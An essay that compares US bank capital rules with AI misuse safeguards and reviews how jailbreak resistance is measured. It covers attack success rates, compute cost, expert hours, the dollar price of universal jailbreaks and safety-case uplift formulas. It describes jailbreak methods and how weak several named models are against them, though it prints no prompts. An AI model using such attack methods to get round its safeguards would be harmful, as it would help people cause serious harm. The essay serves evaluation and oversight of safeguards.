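# Resistance to jailbreaks as a safety buffer, and as a trigger for restricting AI models

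## Bank capital, misuse safeguards and the proposal to compare them

Companies that run advanced AI models use misuse safeguards to prevent users from getting help with things like building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past those safeguards. Some safeguards fail within minutes, while others resist skilled people for weeks. A safeguard's robustness is the effort, time or money it takes to get past it. Capital seems to play a similar role in banking. It absorbs losses on risky loans that could otherwise make a bank fail, and US law restricts a bank in fixed steps as its capital shrinks. Could measured robustness serve as a similar buffer for an AI model, with a fall in it triggering restrictions decided in advance? The question became a practical one in June 2026, when the US government restricted Anthropic's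 model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak.

### One balance sheet

If a bank has assets of 100 (loans, securities, cash) and debts of 92, most of them deposits, the difference of 8 is its capital, which belongs to the owners. If borrowers default and the loans lose 6 in value, assets fall to 94, the debts are still 92, and 2 of capital remain. The owners have lost three quarters of their money, but the depositors have lost nothing. A loss of 9 would instead leave assets of 91 and debts of 92. The bank would then be insolvent, and someone other than its owners would have to bear the missing 1. In the United States, much of that burden can fall on the Deposit Insurance Fund, run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

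Regulators express this as ratios. Dividing capital by all assets gives the leverage ratio, 8 percent in the example. Other ratios weight the assets by risk first. If 20 of the 100 were Treasury bonds with a weight of zero and the other 80 were ordinary loans at full weight, the same capital would be 10 percent of risk-weighted assets. The weights reflect policy choices as much as measurements. In December 1991, for example, Congress told the regulators to count certain loans on apartment buildings at half weight. Regulators keep the leverage ratio as a backstop because it ignores these weights. But the leverage requirement can discourage a bank from holding safe assets when it is stricter than the risk-weighted requirement, according to *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which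 regulates national banks.

### Prompt corrective action

Also in December 1991, Congress tied these ratios to a schedule of sanctions called prompt corrective action, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. Its stated purpose is to resolve the problems of insured banks at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund, rather than to keep each bank open. The law defines five capital categories and leaves regulators to set most of the thresholds. The OCC's current thresholds for national banks are in *Prompt Corrective Action* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, gives the same main figures for the banks the FDIC supervises.

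| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Common equity tier 1 / risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | under 8% | under 6% | under 4.5% | under 4% |
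| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6% | under 4% | under 3% | under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

Common equity tier 1 is, roughly, common shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds instruments such as perpetual preferred stock, and total capital adds weaker forms such as long-term subordinated debt. Tangible equity is tier 1 capital plus any perpetual preferred stock not already in it. A bank must pass all four tests to count as well capitalized, and failing any one of the minimums in the second row makes it undercapitalized.

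Judged by its leverage ratio alone, and counting all its capital as tier 1, the example bank would still be well capitalized after a loss of 3, with capital of 5 against assets of 97 (5.2 percent). A loss of 4 would make it adequately capitalized, 5 undercapitalized, 6 significantly undercapitalized and 7 critically undercapitalized. It would reach that lowest category while still solvent, with capital of 1 against assets of 93.

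As a rule, no insured bank may pay a dividend, or a management fee to a controlling owner, if the payment would leave it undercapitalized. A bank that falls below the "well capitalized" category also faces limits on brokered deposits (money that intermediaries place with banks on behalf of savers) and on the interest it may offer depositors.

The heavier duties start when a bank is classed as undercapitalized. The regulator must monitor the bank closely, and the bank generally has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan that sets out the steps it will take and its capital target for each year. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. The bank may not increase its average assets from one quarter to the next unless the regulator has accepted the plan, the growth is consistent with the plan and the bank's capital ratio is rising fast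 enough. The bank also needs approval for acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business.

The regulator must choose at least one measure from a longer list if a bank is significantly undercapitalized, or if it is undercapitalized and fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan. It can make the bank sell new shares, merge, shrink, give up activities that carry excessive risk, elect a new board, or dismiss directors and senior executives who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized. By default, the regulator must make the bank raise capital or merge, restrict its dealings with affiliates, and cap its deposit rates. It may skip one of these steps only if it determines that the step would not serve the law's purpose. The bank may not give senior executives bonuses, or pay them more than their earlier average, without written approval.

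A critically undercapitalized bank needs the FDIC's prior consent for any material transaction outside the usual course of business and for any material change in its accounting methods. The second requirement makes it harder for a failing bank to appear healthy by changing its accounting. From the 60th day, the bank generally may not pay interest or principal on its subordinated debt. Within 90 days, the regulator must appoint a receiver to wind the bank up or a conservator to run it, unless the regulator documents why another course would be better and the FDIC agrees. That exception lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, over the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception to this requirement is for a bank with positive net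 worth, improving finances and a record of keeping to its plan, and the heads of both agencies must certify that they do not expect it to fail.

Regulators have limited discretion over a bank's category. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a regulator may treat a bank in an unsafe condition as if it were one category lower, but it may not move a bank this way into the critical category, which depends only on the measured ratio. Under the eCFR text, a bank's category takes effect when its regular financial report falls due, when examiners deliver a final report, or when the regulator writes to it. If a material event in between may have lowered its category, the bank has 15 days to report this.

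Regulators are still changing the thresholds. Until 2026, a bank belonging to one of the largest US groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio, which also counts off-balance-sheet exposures, of 6 percent to count as well capitalized. Effective April 1, 2026, the OCC and the other agencies replaced that test with a buffer of at most one percentage point above a 3 percent minimum. Limits on dividends and discretionary bonuses tighten as a bank uses up more of the buffer. The agencies also loosened the rules for small banks that choose to report a single leverage ratio instead of the full set. The FDIC's *Final Rule on Revisions to the Community Bank Leverage Ratio (CBLR) Framework* (2026) lowered the requirement from 9 to 8 percent and extended the grace period for a bank that falls short from two quarters to four. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Finalize Revisions*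 (2026) gives July 1, 2026 as the starting date. Anyone setting similar thresholds for AI models has much less to work from than bank regulators, who are still arguing over where to set theirs after 35 years with this law and with money as the unit.

### The layers of misuse safeguards

In an AI model, a stack of quite different safeguards would take the place of capital. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, describes the stack in a report on what it calls frontier mitigations.

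The layer closest to the model is refusal training. Developers show the model examples of declined requests and then reward answers that people, or other AI systems working from written principles, judge acceptable. The model learns to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions but keeps the knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behavior but not the underlying capability, and can sometimes be undone by further training on a few dozen harmful examples. Developers can also try to keep the knowledge out by filtering the training data, but much of what would help an attacker also helps a vaccine researcher, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

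The next safeguard is classifiers, which are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that screen what a user sends in and what the model sends back. They can block an exchange that the model would have gone along with. Some classifiers use the model's internal signals instead of its text. Over a longer period, developers also monitor for patterns across a user's conversations, including conversations in which no single message gave cause to intervene. If they find misuse, they can ban the account, which slows the attacker down and may expose their identity. Before any of this, identity checks and tiered access limit who can use the most dangerous capabilities.

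Developers combine the layers and let one make up for another. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model with firmer refusals may need fewer limits on access. The Forum also reports that developers test the layers separately and together, since layers that work alone can fail in combination. Most of the layers depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it without classifiers, monitoring or accounts, and can train the refusals away. Robustness can therefore serve as a buffer mainly for models that are available only through a company's own service.

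A narrow jailbreak gets a model to answer one harmful request, or a few. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. A report that "someone jailbroke the model" could refer to either kind, but the difference matters because a serious attack tends to need many answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project requires twenty answers the model should refuse, and that each takes a new narrow jailbreak and five hours of work. The attacker needs 100 hours, and monitoring has twenty chances to detect the attack. A universal jailbreak that took 40 hours to find would cut the work by more than half, and a second attacker with a copy would have almost no work to do.

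### The proposal

The simplest version of the comparison treats a model's dangerous capability as a bank's risky assets, the robustness of the model's safeguards as the bank's capital, and serious harm as insolvency. A more capable model would then need more robust safeguards, just as riskier lending calls for more capital. If robustness fell below a preset level, restrictions would follow in steps. The first might be to require a repair plan with a deadline and to stop admitting new users, and the last would be to withdraw the model. As in banking, the last step would have to come before the buffer ran out.

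The analogy between bank capital and misuse safeguards is tentative, and parts of it fit badly. Capital absorbs an equal amount of losses, since both are measured in money, whereas robustness only makes an attack slower, more expensive and more likely to be noticed. Capability and robustness have no natural common unit, so any ratio between them has to be constructed, for instance by expressing both in hours of an attacker's time. A bank is insolvent once its losses exceed its capital, but misuse also requires a person who wants to cause harm. The record of capital ratios as a warning of bank failure is also open to dispute.

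Several parts of this proposal already exist in law or in published work. The sanctions ladder for banks is US law. Linking safeguards to capability is established practice among AI developers, at least on paper. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which a model that crosses a capability threshold must get suitable safeguards, and the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. The Forum adds that some developers and outside researchers have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate that remaining risk, which is the nearest thing to a capital calculation. Writing on AI regulation has also used bank supervision as a model, though mostly for how examiners work (permanent teams, wide access to internal information) and not for the capital ratio. No published work appears to combine these parts into a schedule of set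 restrictions that apply as robustness falls.

### A different buffer

The word "buffer" already has another use in this field. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between the most advanced models gaining a dangerous capability and that capability becoming widely available. She argues that the price of training the best model keeps rising, but the price of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast. A capability that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy that tries to keep a fixed capability from everyone permanently would therefore have to become more and more invasive, even as it became less effective. She would rather use the buffer to prepare, with better defenses for critical infrastructure, screening of DNA orders, disease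 surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment. She thinks delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier could extend this period a little, but she does not promise that it will be long enough.

Toner's buffer is the time society as a whole has to prepare, and it shrinks as time passes, however well any one company guards its model. Robustness is a property of a particular model and its safeguards, which a developer can lose in a day and sometimes rebuild. But someone with a universal jailbreak for a leading model already has the capability, so society has no time left to prepare for misuse by that person. And once anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, strong safeguards on the original protect very little, and a robustness trigger is of little use.

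## How resistance to jailbreaks is measured

A rule that restricts a model when its robustness falls needs a way to measure robustness. Testers use one of three measures: the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack (the attack's success rate), the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the dollars that a search for one costs. Hours and dollars fit the idea of a buffer better because they measure what an attacker has to spend, but most published results are success rates.

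### Attack success rate

Testers measure an attack success rate by collecting harmful requests that a model should refuse, sending each one in the form of an attack, and having people or another AI model grade the answers. If 30 of 200 requests draw a harmful answer, the rate is 15 percent. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 expert-written prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, works roughly this way. It also pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one and counts how often the model refuses the harmless version, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

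The measured success rate of jailbreaks depends heavily on what the tester allows the attacker to do. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), by Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with whole conversations, in which the attacker could rephrase and escalate after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives some of the results by model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from about 18 percent with single prompts to 73 percent in conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the low single digits to nearly 25 percent. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest single-prompt rates, also in the low single digits, but reached 11 to 16 percent in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high single-prompt rate but the lowest conversation rate, about 8 percent, so whether it ranks above or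 below Claude depends on the test. The model's settings also affect the rate. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest conversation rate, 88 percent, and switching on its reasoning mode cut that roughly in half.

A success rate also depends on how many tries the tester allows. Suppose an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent. The tester would record a success rate of 10 percent with one try per request, 65 percent with ten tries and 88 percent with twenty, all for the same model. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, fixes the number at 15 attacks in a tracker described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Its published rates, from 2.3 percent to 94.3 percent, are for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes) rather than jailbreaks. But Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological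 misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with only one or two tries could easily miss.

A more basic limitation is that the rate does not separate narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. A rate of 20 percent could mean that one attack works on a fifth of all requests, which is closer to a universal jailbreak, or that testers tried many attacks and each worked on a few requests.

### The cost of each try

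*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how testing with a fixed number of attempts can hide differences in how hard models are to jailbreak. Two models are asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A tester who allows ten attempts records a 100 percent attack success rate for both, although the second attack took ten times the effort.

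Ehghaghi and colleagues count the computation behind each attempt in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Running a model once takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. An attacker may also run a second model to rewrite the prompts, or compute how small changes in the prompt would affect the target model. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up all of this computation, including what is used to grade the answers, and plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation per request. They use this curve to find how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. If an attack doesn't reach half within the allowed ten tries, they record the computation needed as infinite. They also calculate how much success the attacker gains per unit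 of computation.

One study tested ten small open models with three attacks that require very different amounts of resources: ready-made templates, a second AI model that rewrites the prompt after each failure, and a search that uses the target's internal calculations. On HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, the results for the templates and the search show how much information a success rate can leave out.

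| Model | Templates: success within ten tries | Templates: computation to 50% success (trillions of operations) | Search: success within ten tries | Search: computation to 50% success (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before safety training | 100% | 9.2 | 100% | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3, after the last training stage | 90% | 25.7 | 54% | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 98% | 13.4 | 81% | 173.7 |
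| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |

Both attacks broke the untrained Tulu 3 every time, but the search needed more than six times as much computation as the templates. The templates succeeded against the two Qwen models at almost the same rate, but needed 70 percent more computation to break the larger one.

More training did not always make a model harder to break. Tulu 3 was hardest to break after its first stage of training, which used example answers. Templates needed 52.4 trillion operations at that point, 40.9 trillion after the second stage, and 25.7 trillion after the third. In a separate comparison, safety training on the model Qwen3-4B increased the computation needed for the templates and the rewriting attack. But the search reached 50 percent success on the safety-trained version, which it had never done on the original model. Within a single model, the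 computation needed also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. An attacker will tend to choose the working method that needs the least computation for the harm they have in mind, so a buffer is only as large as the lowest figure across attacks, and an average would overstate it.

These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and have no separate classifiers and no accounts to ban. Even the compute-heavy search took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow their approach from classical computer security, which rates a system by its "work factor", the computational effort that a break-in takes. But attacking a well-defended commercial model can also take a skilled person days of working out what to try, and that human effort needs a different unit.

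### Hours of expert work

Safe makers have long measured resistance by time. UL, a US testing company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, rates burglary-resistant safes by how long they withstand attacks by its technicians. A safe rated TL-15 must withstand 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools and portable power tools. A TL-30 safe must withstand 30 minutes, and the technicians may also use tools such as cutting wheels and power saws. Only time spent working on the safe counts. Each rating therefore specifies the attackers, the tools, what counts as a break-in, and the minimum time the safe withstood.

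The closest equivalent for AI models is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as strong if it extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide it. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

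The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as progress "between model generations", which goes a little further than the evidence. AISI does not name the two systems, so the difference may be between developers as much as between generations, and two measurements are too few to show a trend. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and by then AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

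AISI's other results suggest that no single number of hours describes how hard a model is to jailbreak. Two recent models from different developers took very different amounts of expert time to break for the same kind of biological request, and one model was much harder to break on biology than on other subjects. Models with openly available weights took very little time to break, as did some closed models with weaker safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, general capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness between models. This matters for the comparison with banks because, on this evidence, a regulator could not infer a model's robustness from its capability, and someone would have to measure both.

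In 2025, Anthropic reported the total hours people had spent trying to jailbreak its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. It first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions. By its estimate, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. In February 2025, the company opened a more practical version to the public for about a week and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions. It estimated that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

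Anthropic's 3,000 hours and AISI's 7 aren't comparable, so they don't show that the prototype was 400 times stronger. Anthropic added up the time of many people with different levels of skill, most of whom made no progress, while AISI timed a successful expert. They also defined success differently. For hours to be comparable across tests, testers would have to agree in advance on the skill of the attackers, how to count their time, and what counts as success, as UL does for safes.

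Attackers can share a universal jailbreak, whereas a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe must start again on the next one. The hours needed to find the first jailbreak therefore indicate little about the effort needed for each later misuse.

### Dollars and the AI Security Leaderboard

Computers can do much of the searching that human experts do, and an attacker can finish sooner by paying to run more searches in parallel. This makes money a more stable measure than hours. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, put a price on jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the main models of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

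The team began with 67 basic techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Neither set was tailored to a particular model.

The attacks had to produce answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half of the requests, which outside specialists reviewed, ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use. The other half are less technical but make the harmful purpose plain. An answer counted only if it passed all three automated graders, which checked whether it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content of a full answer. The graders make mistakes,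 mostly by missing successful attacks.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team used a funnel with three stages, which it applied separately to each domain:

1. Every attack faced 8 requests per domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The attacks that remained faced 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75 percent of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

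The first stage needs only 60,000 attempts per model and should discard few good attacks. An attack that works on 75 percent of requests has less than a 3 percent chance of succeeding on fewer than 4 of the first 8, assuming the results are independent.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
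|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 (estimate) |

The attacks in the table were universal in at least one domain. About 6 percent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in this sense, compared with 77 percent of the expert-built ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 and 46 percent. The expert's attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but far more reliably. The models rarely answered the 360 requests without an attack. When the team sent each request ten times this way, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

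In biology, no attack was universal on any of the four models, including the two that failed badly in other domains. This fits AISI's finding that developers defend biology best, and it means that a single price for jailbreaking a model can mislead. According to the technical report, $58 was the average cost of finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that was universal in at least one domain, but FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the impression that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested.

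The headline prices come from a simple division. The team took what it had spent on a model and divided it by the number of universal jailbreaks it had found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 imply a total of roughly $3,650. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of those 63 may be variations on the same idea. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds the random and expert-built attacks together and calls the result 448 "distinct" jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, but Timm and colleagues themselves developed a second estimate partly to correct for near-duplicates. In outline, it is:

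cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

The imagined attacker tests each attack on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on the remaining 95 of 103 requests to check that it is reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of attacks survive the first check, one attack in 50 is universal, and each attempt costs 20 cents. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per attack and goes through 50 attacks, for a total of about 640 attempts and $128. The estimate is higher if the successful attacks resemble one another, because the attacker is then looking for a few weaknesses rather than many independent ones.

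A universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro by this method, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The method raises the launch post's lowest figure, for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, from $24 to $206. If the attacker skips the quick first check and tests every attack on 103 requests, the costs rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models stays the same under all the assumptions the team tried, but the dollar amounts change, so a rule that named a price would also have to name the method used to calculate it.

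These prices cover only model use, not wages, the cost of replacing banned accounts or the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, which the imagined attacker already has. The test also does not check whether the answers are accurate. Unlike Scale AI's benchmark, it includes no harmless requests, so a developer could improve its score by blocking legitimate chemistry questions.

FAR.AI's largest omission was attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and leaving them out makes the models look stronger than they are. These attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI treats it as a minimum standard, built from attacks that a well-defended model should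 already resist. The figure of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a limit on what this kind of search would cost, and a different method might cost less.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear. The July edition predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The July test could not confirm such an improvement, because it found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already the best possible result. A model could also lose much of its robustness and still get that result. The test would register the decline only once cheap, widely known attacks began to work, whereas bank regulators can see a capital ratio fall from 12 percent to 9.

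## How much resistance a dangerous capability calls for

Robustness to jailbreaks has to be judged against the size of the risk, just as a bank's capital is judged against its assets. By its leverage ratio, a bank with capital of 8 is well capitalized if it holds assets of 100, and critically undercapitalized if it holds 500. The 7 hours that an expert at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to jailbreak one leading system would be ample protection for a model that could save an attacker an afternoon of reading, but almost none for one that could save a year of failed experiments. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats this as an open problem, since developers who test their safeguards still need to decide which measurements to use and what threshold a given level of risk calls for.

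Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose one way to connect a model's dangerous capability to the resistance it needs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an imagined developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that the expected harm from its model with safeguards stays below a set threshold.

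### The evasion-cost curve

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the stages of a real project. Red-teamers then try to get the guarded model to answer them, in any order and any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards), so a jailbreak that produces vague or faulty answers gets only partial credit. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call the result a safeguard evasion cost curve.

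With narrow jailbreaks, the hours an attacker spends rise steadily with the number of requests. A universal jailbreak takes a long time to find, and the attacker gets no answers during that time, but afterwards each answer takes almost no extra time.

Account bans need separate treatment, because constant bans would interrupt the red team and make its results erratic. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for methods that testers cannot legally try. To use invented figures, if a red-teamer gets 20 requests answered in 30 hours but would have lost four accounts, and replacing each account takes 5 hours, the evasion time for those 20 requests is 50 hours.

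The developer combines the individual curves and extrapolates them to get a range of likely evasion times for any number of requests. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be better at evading safeguards than real novices. Its members should have a record of breaking safeguards, earn bonuses for success, own no shares in the company, and be free to look for jailbreaks online or buy them with a novice's budget. If they are more capable than the novices they stand in for, the measured evasion times will be too low, and the developer will overestimate the risk.

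### From hours to risk

Clymer and colleagues turn these hours into a risk estimate with a set of formulas they call an uplift model. The formulas need two more inputs. The first is a time-cost curve, which gives an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time. Specialists estimate one curve for attackers without the AI model and use capability tests to estimate another for attackers with the unguarded version. The second input is a willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how much time attackers will put in before they stop.

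The risk without the AI model is:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the model's help, and f(t) is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. Replacing p_none with p_guarded gives R_guarded, the risk once the guarded model is available. The red team's results determine p_guarded:

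p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests the attacker has made so far, Q is the number they would make per hour with the unguarded model, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Suppose an attacker makes one request every ten hours. With the unguarded model, the 20th request comes at hour 200. If evading the safeguards for 20 requests takes 50 hours, the 20th request comes at hour 250 instead, with the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce risk because some attackers give up before then.

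The model's uplift is the difference between the two risks:

uplift = R_guarded − R_none

Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as an attacker's probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. By that measure, a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts the same as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, although the second adds far more harm. A developer that wants to keep expected harm below a threshold needs the difference between the two probabilities.

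Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formulas:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The AI model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model, and simply spend more time getting answers.
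6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from extra ones.

They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by choosing a high number of attempts. The second assumption would need to be conservative, since a powerful model may tempt people who would otherwise never have tried.

### The buffer ratio

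The formulas may be unnecessary when the red team's results are lopsided. Clymer and colleagues give the case of a model that takes longer to jailbreak than it would save the attacker. The same comparison can serve as a rough counterpart to the capital ratio:

buffer ratio = hours needed to evade the safeguards ÷ hours the unguarded model would save an attacker

This ratio is an illustration for the comparison with banks, not an established measure, and the figures below are invented. Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 800 hours without AI. Ten people attempt it each year, and one in ten of those who finish the work succeeds. The longer the work takes, the fewer people finish it: 60 percent would last 200 hours, 20 percent 500 hours, 12 percent 650 hours, and 5 percent 800 hours.

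| Situation | Hours saved by the unguarded model | Hours to evade the safeguards | Buffer ratio | Hours to finish the project | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | – | – | – | 800 | 0.05 |
| First model, weak safeguards | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 650 | 0.12 |
| First model, better safeguards | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 800 (without using the model) | 0.05 |
| Stronger model, same better safeguards | 600 | 300 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.20 |
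| Stronger model, published universal jailbreak | 600 | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 200 | 0.60 |

With weak safeguards, the attacker spends 50 hours to save 200, a net gain of 150 hours. Better safeguards raise the ratio of time spent to time saved to 1.5, so jailbreaking the model takes more time than it saves and a sensible attacker ignores it. The developer then puts a stronger model behind the same safeguards. A red team would still need 300 hours to get past them, but the model now saves an attacker 600 hours, so the ratio drops to 0.5. Restoring it to 1.5 would require safeguards that take 900 hours to get past. A bank's capital ratio falls in the same way if the bank makes new loans without raising new capital.

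When someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the ratio drops to almost zero for everyone who can find it, and the expected number of successes triples.

The example also shows why one minimum ratio would not suit every model. The stronger model's ratio of 0.5 is twice the 0.25 of the first model with weak safeguards, but the stronger model adds about twice as much risk because its attacker still saves a net 300 hours. It adds 0.15 successes a year to the level without AI, compared with 0.07 for the first model. A regulator that accepted ratios below 1 would therefore have to set a higher minimum for the more capable model. Any hours of resistance beyond a ratio of 1 are a margin for error, in case the red team overlooked an easier way past the safeguards.

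The ratio can change even when the developer does nothing, because the hours saved depend on what other tools an attacker could use. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks also measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a new capability. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every scanner detects the flaw. In the invented example, if a freely available model saved attackers 500 hours, the stronger model would save them only 100 more. The ratio for the stronger model's 300-hour safeguards would rise to 3, even though the world would have become more dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with this by assessing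 both the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

Measuring the hours saved is harder than measuring the hours of evasion. In a trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on a detailed rubric, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. That was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stricter safeguards, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. A better score on a written plan suggests uplift, but nobody can calculate from it how many hours the model would save over months of laboratory work.

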